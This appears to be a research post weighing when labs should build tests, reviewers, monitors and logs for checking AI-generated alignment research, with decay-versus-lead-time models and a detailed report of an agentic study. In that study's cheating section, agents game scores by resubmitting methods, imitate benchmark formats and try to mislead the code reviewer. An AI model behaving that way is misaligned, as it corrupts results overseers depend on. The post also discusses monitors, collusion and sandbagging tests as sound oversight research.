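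| Grading rubric | Petri rubrics in Chen and colleagues | A few weeks (a guess) | Human scoring for comparison |
| Trained reviewer | Researchers recruited by Chen and colleagues | One to three years | Research experience |
| Trusted organisation | METR since 2023 | Probably years | Agreements and reputation |

Even finished infrastructure takes time to use. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. These should take a day, but repairs, reruns and human checks for cheating usually extend the process to at least one or two weeks.

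### Three arguments for starting now

Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes pipeline automation from research automation. In pipeline automation, an AI system carries out a procedure that people have already designed, such as generating test questions or labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder. In research automation, the system does the research itself, including coming up with the ideas. In April 2025, Hobbhahn thought developers could already automate many pipelines, but was much more sceptical that models could automate research.

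He wants pipelines that developers can plug each new model into for an immediate gain in safety. His example is a trusted monitor, a model that watches a more capable one for bad behaviour. Before the new model exists, a lab prepares tests for whether the monitor would collude with other models and whether it is seriously misaligned, along with a way to detect deliberate underperformance. When the model arrives, the lab runs these checks and, if the model passes, uses it as the monitor. The pipeline can stay useful when the model inside it is replaced, which partly answers the objection that tools built early go out of date.

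For research automation, he recommends preparing metrics and writing down well-defined projects that agents can take on later. He expects uneven progress, with agents perhaps taking over much of the technical work on tests and monitoring before they can help much with deciding which threats to test for. Work on supervising systems more capable than people needs new concepts first, so he sees less to gain from automating its pipelines now.

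He thought that building tests was a narrower skill than AI research, so specialised AI systems might build and maintain millions of good tests at least one generation before AI could automate AI research. METR's November update included a task that comes close to testing this. Models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models might still help with the coding, but for now people have to supply the design. The result counts against the objection's assumption that building later will need much less human labour for design, the part that takes the most judgement.

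Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also accounts for integration delays, the time an organisation needs to put new AI systems to use. He imagines that developers have one year with AI systems that triple the pace of research and another year with systems that multiply it by ten. The first year would yield two extra years of progress and the second would yield nine, for a total of 11. He would subtract about half for integration delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work, which leaves roughly six. He calls this estimate quite optimistic.

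A forum comment quotes this passage to argue for building infrastructure early, but Greenblatt was explaining why AI companies will probably fail to produce rigorous safety cases if AI systems that outperform top human experts arrive within four years. The numbers still support the comment's conclusion. If preparation cut the loss from half to a quarter, the same two years would yield about eight extra years of progress instead of six. Greenblatt also points out that about five of the six extra years come from the more powerful systems, and a developer would first need good evidence that those systems won't sabotage safety work. The gain from AI labour therefore depends on having a way to check it beforehand.

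In *Race to the Top*, Duan (2022) argued earlier for preparation, when benchmarks were still rare in AI safety. She didn't expect good ones to appear quickly enough by default. Many of her proposals were about people and institutions. She wanted researchers to gain experience by working on other benchmarks and to draft roadmaps of the tests that might be needed later, and she wanted independent organisations to host this work. "We can and should begin to build benchmark-making capability now", she wrote.

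Her proposal is less likely to go out of date than a plan to write particular tests. After a test saturates, the people who made it still know how to make the next one, and METR could start its November suite with several years of practice. Her argument depends on their skills still applying to new kinds of research, which nobody has measured.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues shows what agents can do when tests already exist. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The agents worked in a loop:

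1. Four AI librarians surveyed earlier research on the problem and wrote up the methods they found.
2. Five research agents worked in parallel. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent the rationale afterwards.
3. An AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. Another checked that the paper matched the code.
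4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours or until scores stopped improving.

For each benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

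A model that rises from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third, the ordinary mean would be 0.33, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

The team kept one more benchmark for each problem hidden from the agents. On all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this held-out test. The team then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri and on larger models. Under Petri, they beat the baseline on almost every problem and conversation length. They also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The team didn't use Petri scores to select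 anything in this part of the study, so those scores are cleaner evidence than the held-out scores.

When agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A lab preparing for a new problem would therefore need more than one good test, which adds to the lead time. If this study's pattern holds, the lab would need at least three benchmarks for the agents to optimise against, one more to hold back, and an audit of a different kind.

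The study rejected a method if it significantly damaged knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but this check missed some of the damage. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods passed because each ability test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. With four times as many questions, the check could have detected drops about half that size.

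### The comparison with human researchers

The 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems and had up to eight hours for each idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour.

They don't treat this as a direct comparison, for good reasons. The people had one attempt and couldn't adjust it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150, which inflates it. The scoring rule was also hard on single attempts, because an idea got zero if there was any benchmark it didn't improve. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.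 Researchers at leading labs might also have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives.

The team also started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well, which suggests that agents don't need a person to pick the starting method, at least for problems with a large published literature. The result is little evidence about whether they need people to choose the problem or the tests, because people had chosen both.

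### Cheating in 1,601 runs

After each run, an AI monitor searched the agents' full records, including their reasoning, for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever the monitor flagged. The team excluded 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer who approved the code. Some runs involved more than one of these.

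Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked well. That is reassuring about the reported results, but the 2.4% rate covers only the cheating that was detected. The monitor and the agents were versions of the same model, so they may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score might tamper with the evaluation or overfit the held-out data.

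### Tests that existed before the agents

The benchmarks in the study's main experiments came from 29 earlier works. Four appeared between 2004 and 2021, eight in 2023, ten in 2024 and seven in 2025. The newest, DeceptionBench, appeared in October 2025, about seven months before Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The oldest, a field experiment on racial discrimination in hiring, supplied material for a test of social bias.

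Chen and colleagues could therefore focus on selecting and adapting tests. For each candidate, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test produced the behaviour it was meant to measure. This check was quick but not very thorough. Even if all 25 labels are correct, up to about 11% of the labels in the full set could be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level.

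This is direct evidence for building the infrastructure early. Twenty-five of the 29 works appeared after Duan's post of December 2022, and together they let the team test agents on ten problems as soon as the agents were good enough. Without them, the team would have had to spend months making tests first, or agents would have produced methods that nobody could score.

The evidence is less favourable than it appears because Chen and colleagues selected tests that still worked. They chose problems with public benchmarks and used a target model only if it scored between 5% and 90% on every safety benchmark for the problem. They didn't count the benchmarks that had already become useless. The target models were also small, at two to seven billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks need to be selected again for each model as the tasks become easier.

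For a stronger target, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the team measured alignment with Petri instead of the public benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve the model and tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had optimised this score directly, and the score covers only the ten problems, so the result doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe.

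Petri dates from 2025, so it too existed before these agents. Its auditor invents new scenarios each time, and a lab can replace the auditor or the judge with a newer model. This is close to the pipeline Hobbhahn wants, and it should go out of date more slowly than a fixed list of questions. The team also rejected solutions that made the target more aware of being tested, because a model might recognise the audit.

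The study's change of title reflects the limits of its results. In the first version, called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, "not a fallible human". The current title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", and the text now contrasts benchmarks chosen in advance with open-ended human judgement. People still decided what to measure. An unknown or very rare failure may have no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues point out that agents then have nothing to optimise. Building tests early had helped with problems that researchers had understood for years, but the study can't show that anyone could have written useful tests for problems they had not yet recognised.

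### Forecasts of the arrival date

No forecast predicts exactly when agents will produce enough alignment research to need this infrastructure. The available forecasts are about AI research in general or human-level AI, and they vary widely.

The fast view gained support in November 2026 from a METR investigation at Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's main estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Zvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that makes them more capable, less than a year away. That extrapolation depends most on the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders can't check because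 Anthropic redacted it.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks in real research. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the popular forecasts implied. METR partly agrees. In its explanation of the time horizon, it writes that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

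*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, falls between these views. It put the median time to artificial general intelligence (AGI) at three years, but expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027 as developers ran out of room to increase spending on reinforcement learning. At the time, METR's horizon was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The doubling time reported in November was also 3.6 months, so METR's measurements did not yet show a slowdown.

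| Forecast | Made | Event | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zvi, from a naive extrapolation | November 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement | Before November 2027 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | AGI, median | Early 2029 |
| Greenblatt, 25–50% probability | February 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 2029 to 2033 |
| Naam | November 2026 | Long, messy research tasks | Later than the popular forecasts |

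AI-generated alignment research probably won't arrive all at once. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research on seven factors that affect how much automation speeds them up. It draws on Carlsmith's and Hobbhahn's views about which work is easiest to automate. AI-generated research may already have arrived in areas where a benchmark can score the work. Chen and colleagues required a short paper for each method partly because their agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them.

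For harder research, the components would be ready at different times. A suite of long tasks that takes a lab nine months to build, starting in December 2026, would be ready in September 2027, shortly before the earliest date in the table. A reviewer also starting that month, with no experience and needing 2.5 years of training, would be ready in mid-2029. That is too late on the fast view, slightly late for the median AGI forecast, and in time for most of Greenblatt's range. A lab that expects to need such reviewers before 2029 would have to recruit people who already have some experience.

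## Weighing decay against lead time

Because lead times differ so much, a lab has to decide separately when to start on each component. Each decision weighs the risk of the component going out of date before it is used against the risk of it arriving too late to check the research it was meant for. The model below measures both losses on one scale. It is an illustration made up for this question, not a published result, and most of its numbers are invented.

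### A model of the finishing date

A lab finishes a component in month f, and AI agents begin producing alignment research in quantity in month t. If t comes before f, the component is worth nothing. If t comes later, the component has been losing value at rate λ in the meantime and is worth e^(−λ(t − f)), where 1 is the value of a fresh component. Nobody knows t, so let p(t) be the probability density of the arrival date. The component's expected value is

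V(f) = ∫ p(t) · e^(−λ(t − f)) dt, over all t later than f.

To see whether a slightly later finish would help, write this as e^(λf) times ∫ p(t) · e^(−λt) dt and apply the product rule. Differentiating e^(λf) gives λV(f). Differentiating the integral, which now starts a little later, gives −p(f). So

V′(f) = λV(f) − p(f).

Here λV(f) is the decay the lab avoids by finishing a moment later, and p(f) is the risk that agents arrive in that moment, before the tools are ready. Delay is worthwhile only while λV(f) is greater than p(f).

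The term λV(f) is also a weighted average of p(t) over all dates after f, with the most weight on the nearest dates. Delay therefore helps only if this average exceeds p(f), the probability density of arrival at f. If the density rises to a single peak and then falls, the best finishing date is never after the peak, however fast the component decays.

Forecasts of this kind tend to peak early and have a long tail. Ord reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but its median is 2030. A lab that used it to forecast the arrival date should aim to finish its checking tools by 2028 at the latest. Agents will probably need checking before they are that capable, so the relevant peak may be earlier.

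### A worked example

Let arrival be equally likely at any time from month 12 to month 36, and let the component have a half-life of 12 months, so that λ = (ln 2)/12, or 0.058 a month. For a finish between months 12 and 36,

V(f) = (1 − 2^(−(36 − f)/12)) / (24λ).

A component with a 12-month lead time is worth 0.54 if the lab starts now and has it ready in month 12, but 0.47 if the lab starts six months later. With a 3-month lead time, waiting nine months to start raises the value from 0.32 to 0.54, because a component started now would sit unused for at least nine months.

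Other half-lives give these values:

| Half-life | Ready in month 3 | Ready in month 12 | Ready in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 12 months | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 36 months | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Month 12 is the best finishing date in every row, though with a 3-month half-life the advantage over month 18 is only about 1%. The decay rate determines how much value a component loses if the lab finishes it too early or too late. With a 3-month half-life, a component finished nine months early loses seven-eighths of its value. With a 36-month half-life, it loses 16% if finished nine months early and 21% if finished six months late.

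For a component with a very long lead time, decay hardly matters. A reviewer who needs 30 months of training is worth 0.21 with a 12-month half-life and 0.24 with a 36-month one. Starting the training six months later would reduce both figures to zero.

### When delay never pays

The example favours waiting more than it should, because it includes a year in which agents certainly won't arrive. The opposite extreme is a constant hazard, meaning that if agents haven't arrived yet, the chance that they will arrive in the next month is always the same. With a hazard of h, p(t) is h · e^(−ht), and the value becomes

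V(f) = h/(h + λ) · e^(−hf), so V′(f) = −hV(f).

This is negative for every λ, so delay reduces a component's value whatever its decay rate. If the average wait is 24 months, a six-month delay reduces the value by 22%, whether the component decays in weeks or lasts decades. A lab that waits a month faces exactly the same future as before, and has been unready for that month.

Some components may still not be worth building. Ord thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, equivalent to a constant hazard of roughly 4.5% a year. At that rate, a component with a one-year half-life would be worth only 0.06 even if it were ready today. If that doesn't justify the cost of building it now, it won't next year either, unless the forecast or the cost changes. Ord is forecasting AI powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned. Agents that produce a lot of alignment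 research should come earlier, so the relevant hazard is presumably higher.

Ord applies the 1 in 5 figure to writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. The book keeps 80% of its expected value because it has a 20% chance of coming too late. This is the same model with λ set to zero, and it suits work that doesn't go out of date.

### Late components, repairs and sudden changes

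A component finished after agents start doing alignment research may still be useful, because they won't begin every kind of research on the same day. If a late component keeps a share r of its value, then V′(f) becomes λV(f) − (1 − r)p(f), where V(f) is still the value without the late share. If r is one half, the best finishing date in the example moves from month 12 to month 24, and the expected value rises from 0.54 to 0.61.

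This favours waiting, though perhaps less strongly than it appears from the numbers. The automated programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe works only if the first agent isn't scheming. If nobody could check that properly, a test that arrives one generation later will be used on research by agents that an unsound predecessor helped to align.

Maintenance strengthens the case for starting early. If repairs stretch the half-life from 12 months to 36, a component ready in month 3 is worth 0.67 instead of 0.32. A lab can also rebuild from scratch. Finishing one version in month 12 and a new one in month 24 raises the expected value from 0.54 to 0.72. Finishing early means paying for upkeep for longer, but repairing a test can be much cheaper than replacing it, as FrontierMath showed.

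The model also assumes that a component decays with age, so one finished later is fresher. That is reasonable for a set of recently solved research problems, but not for saturation. If agents will master a test of fixed difficulty in month 24, it saturates then whether its builders finished it in month 3 or month 12. In the example, the test has a 50% chance of being useful if it is ready by month 12, and 25% if it is ready in month 18. Waiting helps only if the builders learn something that lets them make the test harder.

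A change of paradigm can destroy a component's value in one step. If such changes come at random, at an average rate of μ a month, the chance that none occurs before arrival is e^(−μ(t − f)), so the lab can add μ to λ. One change every five years on average would shorten the 12-month half-life to 9.3 months. The component ready in month 12 would then be worth 0.47, and a six-month delay would lose 0.05 of value instead of 0.07, which slightly favours waiting. A change the lab can foresee is a much stronger reason to wait. If a developer has announced a new architecture for month 9, a tool for the old one finished in month 8 would soon be of no use unless there were old models left to check.

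### Cheaper labour later

If AI labour makes building cheaper, a lab saves money by waiting, but whether it should wait depends on how much readiness is worth. Suppose the cost of a component with a 12-month lead time halves every year, and a fresh component on the arrival date is worth B times today's cost. Each month of delay at first saves 5.8% of today's cost but lowers the expected value by about 0.0104 × B times that cost. The two are equal when B is about 5.5, so if B is higher, the lab should start now even though the price is falling.

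At the extreme, AI systems could build the component within days of a lab needing it, and building it early would add nothing. A 50% chance of this halves the value of building early, and a 90% chance cuts it to a tenth. Either figure could change which component a lab builds first, but the remaining value may still be large. For test design, 90% looks too high at present, because models did poorly when METR asked them to design evaluations.

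AI labour can also shorten the lead time enough that a lab that starts later finishes sooner. Researchers in astronomy and spaceflight have worked out when a later start leads to an earlier finish.

### Slow computers and slow starships

In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when an astronomer should buy a computer. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take N months on today's machine then finishes, after a wait of s months, in month

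s + N · 2^(−s/18).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait, s* = 26 × ln(N/26), where 26 is 18/ln 2. If N is below 26, s* is negative, so the astronomer should start at once. If the calculation would take 41.2 months on the old computer, the best wait is a year. The new computer then needs 26 months, so the job finishes just over three months sooner. *Simulations* (2012) applies the same rule to scientific simulations, but cautions that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

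Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, made a similar calculation for starships. A faster ship that leaves later may overtake a crew that leaves today, so every crew has a reason to wait. Kennedy called this the incentive trap. He showed that if speeds grow steadily, one departure date gives the earliest arrival, and crews that leave after it arrive later. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result for Barnard's Star, six light years away, as a wait of about 635 years followed by a journey of 145.

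*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) restates Kennedy's equations but gives the minimum as 712 years. The formula supports the quoted figures. Centauri Dreams, a blog on interstellar flight, describes Kennedy's example with a present travel time of 12,000 years and speeds that double every century. With those inputs, the best plan is to wait 638 years and then travel for 144.

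The threshold has the same form as for computers. If speeds double every h years, waiting does not get anyone sooner to a target less than h/ln 2 years away at today's speed. Heller measured the growth in top speeds from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe and found a doubling every 15 years, so his threshold is 21.6 years. For a target 100 years away at today's speed, the best wait is 33 years, and the traveler arrives 55 years from now.

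The same rule gives a rough check on the objection to building early. Waiting would get a nine-month suite of tasks finished sooner only if AI halved the total building time at least every 6.2 months (9 × ln 2). That total includes finding experts, timing people on the tasks and reviewing the results, whereas Adamczewski's guess of a twofold speed-up covered only his own work. A reviewer who needs 30 months of training would finish sooner by waiting only if training time halved at least every 21 months, and none of the evidence on training suggests that it does.

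### Where the analogy fails

Gottbrath and colleagues ask only how soon a calculation can finish. The calculation has no deadline, and its answer is as good ten years later as on the first day. A lab that has to check research gains nothing from finishing a component sooner if it then sits unused, but even a small delay can do serious harm if agents have already arrived.

A bigger difference is that the astronomer buys one computer and keeps it. Likewise, Kennedy (2013) writes that once starship voyagers leave, their technology stays as it is while their resources run down. But a lab that builds tests with the help of AI agents can switch to a better model in the middle of the project. If Gottbrath and colleagues' astronomer could upgrade continuously at no cost, they could start the 41.2-month calculation immediately and finish in less than 25 months. Waiting the optimal time and then buying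 one computer would take 38 months in total. Faster tools are therefore a reason to delay only if the lab would have to throw away its earlier work.

Both calculations also assume that progress continues while everyone waits. A commenter on Centauri Dreams pointed out that if nobody bought slow computers, there would be no sales to pay for faster ones. In 1982, the commenter had spent a year running a calculation on a $100,000 machine that a $400 home computer could later have repeated in under two hours. But without writing and testing the code in 1982, the commenter said, there would have been nothing to learn from then. Kennedy replied that most people had missed the point that a group that leaves at the wrong time can end up last.

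Builders of tests learn in the same way, which favours an early start, because a lab can't gain experience of building tests by waiting. In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord made a related point about what he called serial depth. Some projects, such as building a skyscraper, have stages that must be done in order, so extra labour at the end can't make up for a late start. He was less certain of this than of his other points, and noted that examples from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most.

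A tool that is overtaken can still be useful. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a study of oscillating stars, describes a parallel computer that its builders assembled themselves. Soon after they finished it, processors were four times as fast, and just 16 of the new ones could have matched the whole machine. By then, the machine had already made the study's method of analysis feasible.

### Fast progress and early arrival

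Rapid progress in AI is, on balance, a reason to start sooner, because it brings the agents' arrival forward, even though it also makes components decay faster. If everything in the example except building happened twice as fast, agents would arrive between months 6 and 18, and the half-life would be six months. The value of the component with a 12-month lead time would fall from 0.54 to 0.36, even if the lab started today. The best time to start the 3-month component would move from month 9 to month 3.

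A lab doesn't know whether its world is fast or slow, though, and delay does less harm than it first appears because components decay faster when arrival is early. For example, a fast world might have arrival between months 12 and 24 and a half-life of six months, and an equally likely slow world might have arrival between months 24 and 36 and a half-life of 24 months. Finishing a component in month 18 instead of month 12 then loses 0.03 on average, compared with 0.08 if the same two half-lives were unrelated to the arrival date. The loss is smaller because the arrivals that a late component misses are in the fast world, where it would have decayed quickly anyway.

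These averages treat every arrival date as equally important. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that early dates deserve extra weight. He expects the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty to grow with the logarithm of the work done on it, so each unit of work adds less than the one before. An early deadline leaves time for less work, so each unit aimed at it adds more.

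His model compares extra work on AI safety for a world where AI comes soon (within 20 years of 2015) with the same work for a world where it comes later. It multiplies three ratios, for which he collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

| Ratio | Median guess |
|---|---|
| Probability that AI comes soon, relative to later | 0.22 |
| How well present work fits the problem, soon relative to later | 1.5 |
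| Total work the problem will receive, later relative to soon | 10 |

The product is 3.3, so work aimed at the less likely early date was about three times as valuable. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, the result was 0.66, which made work aimed at the later date more valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the true value to be between the two. The guesses varied enough that one person's numbers could reverse the answer, and they date from 2015, so only the method still applies.

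In the example, counting arrivals in months 12 to 24 twice as heavily as those in months 24 to 36 raises the loss from a six-month delay from 0.07 to 0.15. Another reason to prepare for early dates, given in a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, is that work aimed at them tends to stay useful if AI comes later, while the reverse is less often true. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, but that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

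### Sorting the components

Agents already produce some kinds of alignment research, such as the fixes for well-understood failures that Chen and colleagues had them generate, and a lab that wants to check such work needs its tests today. The sorting below is for research that agents don't yet produce in quantity.

| Component | Lead time | Loss of value before use | When to build |
|---|---|---|---|
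| Experienced reviewers | One to three years (estimated from one study's recruits) | Slow for general skills (assumed) | Start now |
| Trusted organisations and agreements | Probably years (estimated from METR) | Slow (assumed) | Start now |
| Logs, stored models and their answers | Short within one lab (assumed) | Slow (assumed) | Start now |
| Suites of long tasks | About nine months (estimated from METR's dates) | Some tests stopped separating strong systems 5 to 14 months after launch (measured, on few tests) | Prepare but do not finish |
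| Autoencoders, probes and monitors | Months (assumed) | Methods mostly carry over to new models, trained parts often don't (measured on a few models) | Prepare but do not finish |
| Recently solved research problems | Weeks to months (assumed) | Large once a new model has trained on the solutions (assumed) | Leave until late |
| Rubrics for a particular kind of research | A few weeks (a guess) | Large if agents produce something else (assumed) | Leave until late |

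Reviewers and organisations belong in the first group mainly because of their lead times, which are better known than their rates of decay. Even if their value fell by half every year, a lab would lose more than it saved by delaying. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about slow-moving institutions, which people can improve only by starting before AI progress speeds up.

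Logs are in this group for a different reason: nobody can go back and record what an agent did last year. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes building research tools that automatically log every prompt, output and decision. Much of the software exists, but developers designed it for running products. Researchers have no agreed way to peer-review these logs, a biology lab's logs don't connect with a physics lab's, and no major journal requires authors to submit them. A lab can start recording now and leave the standards for later. Measurements of how people check research without AI belong in this group too.

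Components in the middle group have a part that is slow to build but stays useful, so the lab can start on it early and leave the quick part, which doesn't last, until later. For a suite of long tasks, the lab can recruit experts, write the software, try out a few tasks and collect ideas for more, and choose the difficulty last. For an autoencoder, the lab can keep the training code and a set of cases in which it knows what a model did and why, and train the autoencoder when the new model is ready. Hobbhahn's pipelines in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* follow the same principle.

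A lab that leaves a component almost finished is relying on notice before agents arrive. If the lab has two months of work left and always gets three months' notice, the component is one month old when agents arrive and, with a 12-month half-life, retains 0.94 of its original value. If notice comes only half the time and the lab otherwise never finishes, the expected value is 0.47, less than the 0.54 it would get by finishing in month 12 regardless. Waiting is worthwhile only if notice comes at least 57% of the time. Since clear notice may never come, a lab should also set a date by which it will finish even without it.

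That date depends on the forecast, which is the least reliable input. Under the fastest forecast, a lab would have to start a nine-month suite by February 2027, so a lab that takes this forecast seriously should move such suites into the first group. Under Ord's median of 2038, the lab could spend several years on reviewers, records and pilot tasks before it finished a suite. The recently solved problems and the rubrics stay in the last group under either forecast, because a lab can assemble them in weeks or a few months once it knows which model and which kind of research it has to check.
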